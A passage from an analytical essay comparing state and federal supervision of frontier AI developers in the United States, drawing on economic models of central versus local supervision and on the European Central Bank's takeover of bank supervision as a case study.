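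The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not conflict in the strict sense, because a developer can obey all three. It can write one framework that meets the requirements of each law. It can also meet every state's reporting deadline by reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Illinois audit breaks no California rule, and New York's ownership filings only add paperwork. Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical".

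There is still duplication, since lawyers must read three definitions and three sets of officials may ask about the same incident. California's law contains a partial remedy: it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but Congress has not created one.

The laws could also diverge over time. California's has a procedure for updating its definitions, and New York's regulator can write rules. If one state changed what counts as a "substantial" modification of a model, an update might require a new report only in that state. The patchwork argument is therefore better as a forecast than as a description of these three laws. It is also stronger for AI law in general, where states have passed different rules on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, but the FRONTIER Act's clause would not have displaced most of those rules.

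### Arguments for a single federal regime

The patchwork argument for a federal law depends on more than differences between state laws. It holds only if developers cannot adapt to each state separately, complying with every state's law costs more than the protection gained is worth, and a federal law would avoid that cost without losing the protection.

The claim about adaptation is sound. A company trains a frontier model once, so the strictest state's rule on training becomes the rule for the whole country. The claim about cost is less convincing for the present laws, because most of the work is assessing the model and writing the framework, which the company must do whether one state requires it or three do. A federal law would not necessarily preserve the protection. The 2025 moratorium would not have done so. The Great American AI Act came much closer to preserving it, because it copied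 some of California's provisions almost word for word and added audits, although its 15-day deadline was looser than New York's and Illinois's.

A second argument, from Bullock, is about expertise and national security. AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, in which case governments will probably need to intervene heavily. Only the federal government could do this, because it has far more regulatory capacity than any state and is constitutionally responsible for national security. Such capacity takes years to build, so Bullock concludes that Congress should start now.

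The first step is a forecast, but the June decision on Fable 5 makes it look reasonable, since the administration already thought one model dangerous enough to restrict. The step about capacity is convincing for tasks such as setting standards for auditors or judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The argument therefore supports a strong federal supervisor, but to conclude that states must stop regulating developers, someone would have to show that state laws hinder that supervisor, for instance by taking up the time of the same few safety staff at each company. Bullock does not claim this, and he wants a federal law with narrower preemption.

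Supporters of preemption also point to spillovers between states, which both strict and lenient rules can cause. If California tells a San Francisco company how to train a model, Texans get the resulting model without having had a vote on the rule. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that the June draft aimed to keep the governance of frontier AI "centralized at the federal level". The spillover argument is strong against a state rule that makes models worse for everyone else, but weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, because Texans can read the framework too. A federal floor would deal with states that require too little, but only a ceiling would deal with states that require too much, so anyone who prefers a ceiling has to think that overly strict state rules are the greater danger.

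### Arguments for keeping the states

Those who want states to keep legislating often argue that nobody knows yet which rules for frontier AI work, so different states should try different rules and Congress can adopt the best. Something like this has happened. California wrote disclosure rules, New York added an office in its financial regulator, and Illinois added audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensed auditors after its lawmakers dropped a plan to create them immediately. Congressional drafts then borrowed from all this work.

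The three state laws are a flawed experiment because the same handful of companies are subject to all of them and sell the same models in every state. Nobody can compare developers under Illinois's rules with similar developers outside them. States can show that a rule is workable and that the industry survives it, but they can hardly show that it prevents accidents.

The argument from federal inaction is simpler. Congress seldom passes AI laws and states do, so a ceiling would freeze whatever Congress managed to agree on while the technology kept changing. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, 2026). Bullock worries less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027,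 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be larger and stricter rules more popular. In an early example, California lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December 2026 for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The three-year limit in the June draft would have reduced this danger, but the states created this whole body of law in less time than that.

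Defenders of preemption can reply that Congress is slow partly because the states have acted, since a bargain requires something to trade. Obernolte did accept a federal regulator in exchange for preemption. But the December bills would create a regulator without preemption in return, and if one of them passes, this argument will look weak.

The last argument is that states could still supervise developers if the federal supervisor is weak, unwilling or blocked by a court. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who would have run the June scheme, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly everything to an Under Secretary whose office does not exist yet. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points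 to the legal risk of replacing named state laws with a federal scheme that "might not survive review". If judges struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, developers would answer to neither federal nor state supervisors.

States could not at present replace a failed federal supervisor, because they have no inspectors inside the companies and, if Bullock is right about Illinois, too little capacity to run a demanding audit programme. They do have a right to incident reports, attorneys general who can sue, and legislatures that can pass a stricter law within a year or two. Under the July FRONTIER Act, states could still have sued, and would have kept access to reports if they opted in, but they could not have passed stricter laws in the areas it covered.

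## What economic models predict about central and local supervisors

The arguments in Congress about expertise and spillovers are versions of older claims in economics. The classic case for local decisions is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that officials who turn it into statistics for a central board have to lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. He concluded that the people who know the circumstances should decide, and he relied on them learning from market prices what was happening elsewhere. Supervisors have no such prices, so an inspector in California can learn a lot about a local developer without learning how much a failure of its model would harm people in Portugal.

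Wallace Oates made the case for local decisions more exact in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a public service costs the same whichever level of government provides it, and affects nobody outside the area, then letting each area choose how much it wants will serve people at least as well as giving every area the same amount. If Texans want new AI models quickly and Californians want more testing first, a single standard will disappoint someone. But California can hardly get more testing of a model without Texas getting it too, so Oates's conditions fail.

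The classic case for central decisions is that local supervisors ignore spillovers. This can make them too strict as well as too lenient. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) explains that tough supervision usually helps a bank's creditors and hurts its shareholders. A supervisor who cares only about people at home will therefore be too lenient if the shareholders are at home and the creditors abroad, and too tough in the reverse case. The paper cites a study of the global financial crisis that found evidence of this bias. For AI, the same reasoning predicts leniency where a developer has its headquarters and strictness in places that have only its users.

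Economists also disagree about which level knows more. Ampudia and colleagues note that local supervisors may better understand a firm's products, managers and legal structure, but that a central authority can often pay for better staff and compare one firm with another. Several newer models focus instead on the problem that firms and local officials change their behaviour when a central supervisor arrives.

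### When firms hide more from a tougher inspector

*Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2017) starts from the spillover argument but gives a reason not to centralise completely. In the model, a bank borrows from investors at home and abroad, lends the money out, then privately learns how likely the loans are to succeed. If their prospects are poor, it may be better to end them early and recover part of the money. The bank's owners would get nothing from that, so they keep the loans going unless an inspector finds the problem and forces them to end the loans.

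An example with invented numbers shows why two honest inspectors would disagree. Suppose a bank has lent 100, of which 40 came from investors at home and 60 from abroad. Ending the loans early would recover 90, of which 36 would go to the home investors. If the loans succeed, the total benefit is 120, of which 57 stays at home. A central inspector, who counts everyone, ends the loans if their chance of success is below 90/120, or 75%. A local inspector, who counts only people at home, ends them if it is below 36/57, or about 63%. The two disagree when the chance is between 63% and 75%. Seru reports in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that American federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners do, which gives some support to the assumption that local supervisors are more lenient.

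The central authority decides in advance how often its own inspector will visit. Colliard calls this frequency λ, which ranges from 0, when every inspection is local, to 1, when every inspection is central. The bank then decides how hard to make the inspector's job by complicating its structure, lobbying, or holding out the prospect of jobs to officials. These efforts raise *d*, the probability that an inspection reveals nothing, at a cost *C(d)* that rises more steeply as *d* increases. Because the central inspector is more likely to end the loans, a higher λ gives the bank more reason to hide.

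Central inspections are therefore worth more when they succeed, but they make all inspections less likely to succeed. The expected benefit of supervision is proportional to

(1 − *d*) × [1 − (1 − λ)χ]

where χ is the share of a successful central inspection's benefit that a local inspection would miss. Suppose that a successful central inspection is worth 100 and a successful local one is worth 50, so that χ is 0.5. Suppose also that the bank hides enough for 10% of inspections to fail if all are local, 30% if half are central, and 50% if all are central. The expected benefit is then 45 with local inspections only, 52.5 with an even mix and 50 with central inspections only. The mix does best, even though each successful central inspection is worth twice as much as a local one.

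Mixing central and local inspections reduces hiding only if the authority can commit to the schedule, for instance by writing it into law. Once the bank has decided how much to hide, the authority would always rather send its own inspector. The result also assumes that the bank chooses one level of hiding for the whole inspection cycle. If it could hide more before central visits and less before local ones, mixing inspections would no longer reduce hiding. Long-lasting measures, such as a complicated corporate structure, fit this assumption better than deleting a few files does.

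Local knowledge plays no part in the result. Colliard assumes both inspectors are equally skilled, and in his model local supervisors are useful only because firms fear them less. That is an odd reason to prefer local supervision, and there may be better ways to get the same benefit. If hiding becomes costly fast enough, the model supports more central inspection. A law that punishes firms for misleading a supervisor, as the EU's AI Act does, should strengthen the case for central inspection.

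The model also implies that a central authority should inspect firms where spillovers are large and where the central and local inspectors would disagree. A central inspection adds nothing if a bank is so weak that even the local inspector would end its loans, or so sound that both inspectors would leave it alone. Size doesn't matter in the model, because the benefits of inspection and the bank's reasons to hide grow with size at the same rate. Colliard calls this a knife-edge result and says that researchers would have to measure which grows faster in practice.

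Centralisation and cross-border business also reinforce each other. If central inspections become more frequent, foreign investors expect to lose less and accept a lower interest rate, so the bank borrows more from them. More of any loss then falls abroad, which makes the local supervisor more lenient and strengthens the case for central inspection. A bank can also remain domestic and locally supervised, because the central authority may see no reason to step in while the bank has no foreign investors, and foreign investors stay away while the authority has not stepped in. One test for supervision by the European Central Bank is whether more than 20% of a bank's assets or liabilities cross borders within the system. Colliard objects that such a test ignores how central supervision changes that percentage. The problem is less pressing for frontier AI developers, which already sell in many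 countries.

### When the centre decides and local staff search

In the hub-and-spoke model of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, the central authority cannot send its own inspectors, as it can in Colliard's model, and has to act on what local supervisors find. The local supervisor chooses how much effort to put into inspection, and more effort makes it more likely to discover what a bank is doing. It always reports its findings truthfully, but may prefer not to find anything.

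In this model, the central supervisor is tougher than the local one, either because it loses less by intervening or because it cares more about the damage when a bank fails. Both would leave the safest banks alone and intervene in the riskiest, but only the central supervisor would intervene in the banks in between. The local supervisor is worse off when it discovers one of these banks, because its report will lead to an intervention it opposes.

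This gives the local supervisor a reason to search less. But some banks that would have met the local standard find the tougher central one too demanding, so they give up on complying and take the risks they prefer. The local supervisor does want to catch these very risky banks, and having more of them gives it a reason to search harder.

If the two supervisors nearly agree, the local supervisor puts more effort into inspections after centralisation and banks become safer. If they disagree strongly, that effort falls and banks can become riskier even though the official standard is stricter. Effort can also fall to zero. If banks expect no inspections, none of them adjusts to the standard, and many end up in the middle group that the local supervisor would rather not discover, so it has no reason to start inspecting. The centre would then do better to return the decisions to the local supervisor.

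A numerical example in the paper shows how this could happen. The local supervisor sees intervention as about twice as costly as the centre does. When the centre takes over the decisions, the probability that an inspection discovers a bank's portfolio drops from about 4.1% to 1.5%, and the share of banks that ignore the threat of intervention rises from 9% to 35%. But the average chance that a bank's investments succeed, after any intervention, falls only from 67.2% to 66.8%. The centre still slightly prefers this outcome to full delegation, because it can apply its stricter standard to whatever the local supervisor finds. With the same numbers, local effort could also settle at zero, in which case delegation would be better.

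The local supervisor's incentive to search also depends on why the centre is tougher. A centre that only intervenes more readily still imposes the same remedy as the local supervisor would. But if the centre is tougher because it cares more about the damage from failure, it also imposes a stricter remedy. The local supervisor then gains less even from catching the banks that both want to correct, so it has even less reason to search.

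The hub-and-spoke arrangement may therefore work worst where the local supervisor is most lenient, which is also where a central decision-maker could do the most good. The centre can reduce the problem by keeping the right to take over a firm's supervision, or by putting its own staff in charge of inspection teams. The AI Office may face a similar problem when it asks a national authority to inspect an AI system on its behalf. Unlike the centre in the model, however, it can carry out the inspection itself.

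### When firms reorganise

A firm can also respond to a new supervisor by changing its legal structure. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) studies a bank that can operate abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is part of the parent bank, so the parent's home supervisor oversees both. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own supervisor in the foreign country. If the subsidiary fails, the parent does not have to cover its losses, but if the parent fails, the subsidiary's remaining assets can help pay the parent's depositors.

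The foreign supervisor considers only the losses that the foreign deposit insurer might have to cover. It ignores two effects on the home country. Inspecting the subsidiary can help the home supervisor decide whether to inspect the parent. But making the subsidiary safer reduces the profits it earns when risky investments pay off, and those profits might have covered losses at home. A central supervisor considers both effects. The first can lead it to inspect a subsidiary that the foreign supervisor would leave alone, and the second can lead it to leave alone one that the foreign supervisor would inspect.

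The bank's response depends on how expensive its foreign unit is to inspect. If it is expensive, the central supervisor may inspect it where the foreign supervisor would not have. The bank can avoid this by converting the subsidiary into a branch, which supervisors have less reason to inspect because the parent's assets back it. It may also close the foreign business. If the unit is cheap to inspect, the central supervisor may inspect a subsidiary less than the foreign one did, so the bank has a reason to open a subsidiary or convert a branch into one. Whenever the bank converts from one form to the other, supervisors end up monitoring it no more than before, and possibly less.

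Less monitoring does not always leave people worse off. If branches cost no more to run than subsidiaries, converting a subsidiary into a branch raises total welfare in the model because the two units cover each other's losses. Converting a branch into a subsidiary lowers welfare and costs the public more. Closing the foreign unit also lowers welfare unless public money is very expensive to raise. Calzolari and colleagues conclude that national supervision can do better than central supervision because it commits supervisors to toughness or leniency that a central supervisor would later abandon.

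Real banks do reorganise, and they do not always avoid a central supervisor. In January 2017 the Nordic bank Nordea converted its subsidiaries in Denmark, Finland and Norway into branches. Later that year, it announced it would move its headquarters from Sweden to Finland, a move that put it under the central supervisor, the European Central Bank.

National supervisors can also change how a bank works. Zeng (2022) models a bank that could use money from a healthy subsidiary to rescue a troubled one in another country. If the two subsidiaries hold similar assets, national supervisors may block the transfer even though it would do more good than harm, whereas a central supervisor would allow it.

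These results depend heavily on deposit insurance, which has no equivalent in AI. But ownership also affects who supervises a product such as the Lisbon firm's hiring tool. A developer that disliked the AI Office's approach could license its model to an outside firm instead of building the tool itself, although the AI Office would still supervise the model.

### One supervisor to capture or several

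In Colliard's model, lobbying is one way to make an inspection fail. Boyer and Ponce (2012), in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, ask whether a single supervisor is easier to capture than several, and find that splitting supervisory powers is better for society when capture is a concern.

*Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (Boyer, 2013) models a bank that faces two kinds of risk and supervisors who may find evidence about each. A dishonest supervisor can offer to hide what it knows in return for a bribe. To prevent this, the government has to make honest reporting pay at least as well as the bribe. A single supervisor that holds all the evidence can offer to hide more, so the government must offer it larger rewards or leave the bank with less to gain from hiding its risks. If two supervisors each hold half the evidence, each has less to hide. In the model,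 society does at least as well with two supervisors as with one.

The two supervisors, however, divide the work by subject rather than by territory. One could oversee the soundness of each bank and the other the bank's effect on the financial system, and both could be central. Applied to AI, the argument supports separate offices for cyberattacks and biological weapons within one federal agency as much as it supports sharing power with the states. Boyer also lists drawbacks that could outweigh the benefit of having two supervisors. They may duplicate each other's work, and a single supervisor that sees everything may understand the firm better.

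Fraccaroli argues in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* that a second supervisor makes capture harder, even if both supervisors can see the whole firm. But this protects the public only if either supervisor can act alone. If both must agree before acting, the firm needs to win over only one. The same is true if the firm can choose its supervisor. Fifty state supervisors would be hard to capture if each could stop a dangerous release, but easy to capture if a developer could move to the most lenient state and the other forty-nine had to accept that state's decision.

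### A worked example

None of these models can show how large any effect is. They use numbers chosen to show that an outcome is possible, and different numbers can change which arrangement does best. A simpler invented example makes it easier to see which numbers matter.

Suppose a problem at an AI developer could cause harm worth 100, 20 of it in the developer's home state. Delaying the model to fix the problem would prevent the harm but cost the home state 15. The local supervisor, which knows the company well, has a 0.8 probability of detecting the problem, and the central supervisor has a 0.5 probability. Each supervisor compares the cost of delay with the harm it cares about.

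If the chance of harm is 30%, the expected harm is 30 in total but only 6 at home. The local supervisor will not spend 15 to prevent a loss of 6, so it does nothing even if it finds the problem. The central supervisor would gain 30 − 15 = 15 by acting, but it finds the problem only half the time, so its expected gain is 7.5.

If the chance of harm is 90%, the expected harm is 90 in total and 18 at home, so both supervisors would act. The gain from acting is now 75. The local supervisor has an expected gain of 0.8 × 75 = 60, and the central one 37.5. The table also covers hub-and-spoke supervision and a form of parallel supervision in which the two supervisors search independently, share nothing, and either may act alone.

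| Arrangement | Expected gain at a 30% chance of harm | Expected gain at a 90% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0 | 60 |
| Central only | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Hub-and-spoke, local detection stays at 0.8 | 12 | 60 |
| Hub-and-spoke, local detection falls to 0.4 | 6 | 30 |
| Parallel | 7.5 | 67.5 |

Hub-and-spoke supervision looks best at 30%, as long as local inspectors keep searching as hard as before. If they search half as hard because they dislike what the centre does with their findings, the gain falls from 12 to 6, which is less than the centre would achieve alone. Inspectors choose how hard to search before they know what they will find, so their reduced effort also causes a loss of 30 in the clear-cut case, where both supervisors would have wanted to act.

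Parallel supervision does well at 90% because a problem escapes only if both supervisors miss it, which happens 10% of the time. At 30% it does no better than the centre alone, because the local supervisor does not report what it finds. A duty to share findings would raise the gain at 30% to 13.5. The table leaves out the cost of inspections, and parallel supervision requires two sets of them.

The choice between purely central and purely local supervision depends on how common each kind of problem is. The local supervisor acts only if the chance of harm is above 75%, while the central supervisor acts if it is above 15%, so they disagree when the chance is between those two figures. If the two kinds of problem in the table were the only ones, central supervision would do better only when more than three-quarters of problems were of the 30% kind. If developers hid more from the central supervisor,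 as Colliard predicts, and its detection rate fell to 0.3, that share would have to be above 89%.

The example also assumes that only a fifth of the harm falls at home. If more than half fell at home, the local supervisor would also act at 30%, and would then do better than the centre in both cases.

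## How the European Central Bank took over large banks

The hub-and-spoke models are simplified versions of a real reform. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. Under the new system, called the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the ECB is in charge, but national authorities still employ most inspectors.

### Why governments moved supervision

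Before the financial crisis of 2008, European banks expanded across borders while each country still supervised its own. *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory* (Dell'Ariccia, 2016) describes how banks in several countries grew large enough to be hard to supervise, and how the cost of supporting them later overwhelmed public finances. Ireland spent about €64 billion rescuing its banks. Such rescues raised public debt and led investors to doubt whether governments could repay it, which weakened the banks that had lent to those governments. In June 2012 euro-area leaders promised to "break the vicious circle between banks and states". *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), a report by the European Court of Auditors, links that phrase to the plan for a banking union.

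The leaders also agreed that the euro area's rescue fund could put money directly into failing banks, but only after a single supervisor had started work. Germany and other likely contributors did not want to pay for the mistakes of supervisors they did not control.

They had reasons to expect such mistakes. A national supervisor may be lenient with a large domestic bank and overlook losses abroad, and Dell'Ariccia adds that competition makes this worse. If one country tightens supervision, its banks lose business to foreign rivals, so each country chooses laxer supervision than all of them would choose together. In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2024) also says that before 2014, cross-border risks often went unnoticed and standards differed by country. The ECB is not neutral about the system it replaced, but the bank rescues support its account.

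### Which banks the ECB supervises

The European Commission first proposed that the ECB supervise all of the roughly 6,000 banks in the euro area. Germany, which has hundreds of small savings banks, objected, and governments settled on a division by importance. A bank counts as "significant" if it meets any one of these tests:

- its assets exceed €30 billion;
- it matters to its country's economy, for instance because its assets exceed 20% of national output and €5 billion;
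- it has subsidiaries in other participating countries, and the ECB considers its cross-border business large enough;
- it has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

Some of these tests have little to do with spillovers. A bank with a few billion euros in assets can qualify in Malta or Latvia, while a German bank several times its size does not. The failure of a small country's biggest bank may do limited harm abroad, but it can ruin that country's public finances, and the national supervisor may find such a bank especially hard to discipline.

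The auditors counted 129 significant banking groups in 2016, with more than €21 trillion in assets, and about 3,200 smaller banks. By January 2023 the ECB supervised 111 groups, which held 82% of the system's banking assets, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023).

National authorities supervise the smaller banks day to day. The ECB oversees this work, can issue general instructions, and can take over the supervision of a smaller bank whenever it thinks this necessary. It also grants and withdraws every bank's licence. National authorities kept responsibility for consumer protection and the fight against money laundering.

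### Who holds the power over small banks

L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, challenged this division in court. It had more than €30 billion in assets but wanted to stay under German supervision because its business was very safe. The rules allow an exception if "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate to class a bank as significant. The EU's General Court rejected L-Bank's case in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2019. L-Bank had argued that German supervision would be good enough, but it had to show that German supervision would achieve the law's aims better than the ECB could.

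The courts also held that governments had given the ECB exclusive competence over the main supervisory tasks for all banks, large and small. National authorities that supervise small banks are therefore helping the ECB do its own job, and the ECB does not have to prove in each case that it would do that job better.

Germany's Constitutional Court disagreed in July 2019. It upheld the banking union, but held that national authorities supervise small banks under powers they had never given up. Under either view, the ECB can take over supervision of a small bank if it needs to. The disagreement would matter more if the EU tried to expand the ECB's role, because the German court accepted the system only on a strict reading of the ECB's tasks. The AI Act leaves less room for such a dispute over general-purpose models, since it gives national authorities no share in supervising them.

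### The review before the handover

In 2014, before the ECB began supervising large banks, it and the national authorities examined 130 banks with about €22 trillion in assets. They checked whether the banks had properly valued a sample of their loans and other assets, which involved inspecting the files of about 119,000 borrowers. They then tested whether each bank could survive a severe recession.

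For the first time, the inspectors applied one definition of a bad loan everywhere: a loan more than 90 days overdue, or one that the borrower will probably not repay in full. This raised the banks' reported bad loans by €136 billion, or about 18%, to €879 billion. They also found that banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion. Twenty-five banks, nine of them Italian, were short of capital by a combined €25 billion. Twelve of them had raised enough during 2014, before the ECB published the results in October.

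The results support the complaint that national supervision had been inconsistent, since a loan that counted as bad in one country could pass as healthy in another. They are weaker evidence that national supervisors had been lenient. The overvaluation was only about 0.2% of the banks' assets, and Italy's long recession would have produced many bad loans under any supervisor. The ECB also had a reason to be strict, because it would soon be responsible for any problems it missed. National authorities did much of the inspecting under common instructions, so the review doesn't show what a central team could have found without them.

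### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a large bank is underestimating its losses on property loans, and its supervisors want it to hold more capital. The case begins with the bank's joint supervisory team, which includes staff from the ECB and national authorities. An ECB official called the coordinator leads the team. Each year the team scores the bank's business model, management, capital and access to cash, and drafts a decision on what the bank must change.

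The draft goes to the Supervisory Board, which has a chair, a vice-chair, up to four other ECB representatives and one member from each participating country's supervisor. National officials therefore hold a large majority, although the law requires them to act in the interest of the whole EU. The board has five working days to consider the draft. If the decision would hurt the bank, the bank then gets two weeks to comment.

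The board cannot adopt the decision itself, because the EU treaties leave the ECB's binding decisions to its older governing bodies. It sends a complete draft to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates and consists of the ECB's executives and the heads of the national central banks. The council has up to ten working days to object, and if it doesn't, the decision takes effect. The standard procedure takes about five weeks, or three if the bank has nothing to object to, plus the time the team spends on its draft. A bank that disagrees can ask an internal review panel for a non-binding opinion and can sue in the EU's courts.

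In the first year the Supervisory Board took 1,450 decisions. Nearly half, 661, were about whether people were fit to run a bank, and only 119 came from the yearly assessments. The board's chair admitted that the Governing Council could not check every detail and "has to trust the Supervisory Board". The European Court of Auditors criticised the procedure as complex and recommended that the ECB delegate routine matters, which it later did. The procedure gives every country a voice before the ECB acts, but taking weeks to decide would be of little use if a danger developed in days.

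### What national staff still do

The auditors' 2016 report describes in the most detail who does the work. They interviewed ECB staff, examined internal documents and sent questionnaires to banks and national authorities, but they could not see many files because of a dispute over access. In March 2016 the joint teams had the equivalent of 846 full-time staff from national authorities and 455 from the ECB. National members work from their own authority's offices. They take instructions from the ECB's coordinator for the bank, but their own authority pays and promotes them and decides whether to move them to other work.

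This mix was meant to weaken the ties between a bank and its home supervisor. Under the ECB's guide, a coordinator should generally not come from the bank's home country, but 18 of 123 did. Most teams for the largest banks drew at least 70% of their staff from the bank's home country. Keeping these people preserves local knowledge, but it may also preserve some of the old sympathies.

The ECB had no way to make national authorities supply enough staff. In 2013 they offered the equivalent of 1,005 people, but later surveys reduced the figure to 834, and only 801 were in place in January 2015. The number fell partly because some authorities had mistakenly counted inspectors who belonged elsewhere. The ECB asked 12 authorities for more staff, but seven still fell short of its expectations. Some members of the Supervisory Board said they had never made a commitment and had only reported how many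 people were doing the work. The ECB told the authorities in writing that it had only about 60% as much capacity per bank for ongoing supervision as its American counterparts.

Inspections at the banks' premises depended even more on national staff. Between January and October 2015, supervisors carried out 235. The ECB led 29 and supplied 8% of the inspectors. Its teams had asked for 576 inspections that year, but it approved only 250, partly for lack of staff. Only three national authorities had all the necessary skills, and one had almost none. After an inspection, the bank could wait up to 19 weeks for its final recommendations, by which time the findings might be out of date.

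The auditors recommended that the ECB send many more of its own people on inspections, and the ECB agreed. Seven years later, in its reply to a second audit, the ECB (2023) said its own people made up about 7% of on-site staff. In 2021, it had failed to find staff for 10% of its priority investigations in one category and 26% in another, and it said it had "no formal powers to compel" national authorities to keep their staffing promises. It planned to hire 43 more permanent staff in 2023, mainly to replace outside consultants. The joint teams had improved more, and national authorities were by then only 4% short of the staff they had promised in 2019.

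These figures show a weakness of hub-and-spoke supervision that the economic models mostly leave out. Those models are about how hard local staff search, but the ECB first had to get staff from the national authorities that employed them. It could offer those authorities little in return, and in 2015 it did not even reimburse the staff's salaries for inspections abroad.

### Was the central supervisor tougher?

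The European Court of Auditors published its second audit, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement*, in May 2023. It examined how the ECB handled credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. The auditors studied the 2021 round of yearly assessments, including a sample of 10 banks with many bad loans. The ECB spent €577.5 million on supervision in 2021.

The Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reported that auditors found the ECB applied its rules inconsistently and was lenient towards the riskiest banks. Central supervision was supposed to cure this fault. The ECB also took too long to make decisions on capital, and nine of 22 national supervisors had not supplied enough staff for the joint teams. One complaint was that the ECB had given banks with more old bad loans more time to set money aside against them.

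The ECB accepted most of the recommendations but disputed the charge of unequal treatment. It said it treated banks in the same situation alike, and that a bank with a larger problem needed longer to solve it. It argued that banks might have harmed the wider economy if they had moved too fast. It also pointed out that banks' bad loans had fallen 48% by the end of 2020, from €866 billion in early 2017, when it published its guidance.

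That large fall does not settle the argument. Economies were recovering for most of the period and some governments helped banks to sell their bad loans, so the ECB was not responsible for all of the improvement. But the auditors did not show that faster deadlines would have worked better. The ECB's defence also shows that it spared weak banks out of concern for the economy, much as local supervisors are said to do, although its concern was for the whole euro area. Central supervision may remove the wish to protect a national favourite, but a central supervisor can still be reluctant to act against firms that it thinks the economy depends on.

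The ECB had meanwhile commissioned a small group of former supervisors from Europe, North America and Japan to review its yearly assessments. The group had access to the ECB's documents for seven months and held more than 70 meetings, according to the ECB's *La BCE salue les recommandations* (2023). The group's report, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process* (Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable than the audit. It concluded that the ECB had become an effective and respected supervisor and had used detailed methods to bring together many national approaches, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes assessment of the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process* (2023).

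The experts thought those methods had served their purpose. They recommended leaner procedures, more room for supervisors' judgement and more attention to banks' largest risks. They also wanted the ECB to do more about weak business models and poor management (ECB, 2023). They most sharply criticised how the ECB set capital requirements. The ECB blended its own analysis with the banks' estimates of their risks, an approach the experts called "conceptually weak", according to FX Empire's *ECB told not to take banks' word for it when assessing risk*. In response, the ECB planned to spread some assessments over several years and let its teams concentrate on the most important risks, as the Debrecen Sun's *ECB welcomes expert group recommendations on European banking supervision* reported.

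In the two reviews, the auditors wanted the ECB to apply its rules more evenly, while the experts wanted its staff to rely less on detailed rules. A new central supervisor probably needs uniform methods at first, because its staff come from countries with different habits. Those methods can later stop experienced staff from using what they know about a particular bank.

### The banks' verdict

For their first report, the auditors also asked all 129 significant banks to compare the new supervisor with the old one, and 69 replied. A third of those said off-site supervision had improved, about half saw no change, and 12% said it had got worse. On efficiency, 25% saw a decline and 14% an improvement. The banks worried less about a loss of local knowledge, and 83% said the team members they had met knew enough about their particular risks. This may be in large part because many team members came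 from the home country's supervisor.

Nearly half of the banks said they could not work out from the ECB's explanations what had determined their yearly score. A bank may complain about a supervisor because it is doing its job, and some might have said the same about any score they disliked. But a bank that does not understand its score will find it hard to improve.

Audits and expert reviews are good at finding missing staff, slow procedures and rules that officials apply unevenly. They are much less useful for judging whether the ECB's takeover made banks safer, since nobody can observe the same bank under its old supervisor in the same year. The ECB did not have a good measure of its own effectiveness either. The auditors asked for one in 2016, and in 2023 the ECB was still exploring how to judge its performance from observable outcomes. In the Council of the European Union's *Council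 conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 12/2023* (2023), EU finance ministers called for regular evaluations to continue. Researchers can also test the effect of ECB supervision by using the €30 billion threshold to compare banks that moved to the ECB with similar banks that stayed under national supervision.

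## How banks changed under the European Central Bank

Most economists who have studied the ECB's takeover of bank supervision compare how banks that moved to the ECB in November 2014 changed with how banks that stayed under a national supervisor changed over the same period. If lending grew by 2% at the banks that moved and by 6% at the banks that stayed, the estimated effect of ECB supervision on lending growth is minus four percentage points. A recession that hits both groups equally does not affect the estimate. The method suits this reform because both groups followed the same basic capital rules, but only one changed supervisor.

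The comparison fails if something else happened to one group at the same time. Size is an obvious concern because the ECB took over supervision of the biggest banks. Some of them also faced extra capital requirements in these years, and very low interest rates may have affected global banks differently from regional ones. The banks that moved to ECB supervision also had time to prepare, because by October 2013 they knew the details of the plan and that a review of their assets was coming. If a bank cleaned up its loans in 2013, a study that counts 2013 as "before" will probably understate the effect.

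### The same borrower at two banks

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used the German central bank's register of loans from 2008 to 2017 to study 43 banks, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with German supervisors. The banks that moved had average assets of €205 billion, compared with €24 billion for those that stayed.

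The main measure is the risk weight of a loan, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against it. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million, so a bank with lower weights needs less capital. These 43 banks calculate the weights with their own models, mostly from an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year. Supervisors approve the models, review them annually and can tell a bank to make them more cautious. A risk weight therefore depends on both the bank's assessment of the borrower and how cautious the supervisor requires the bank to be.

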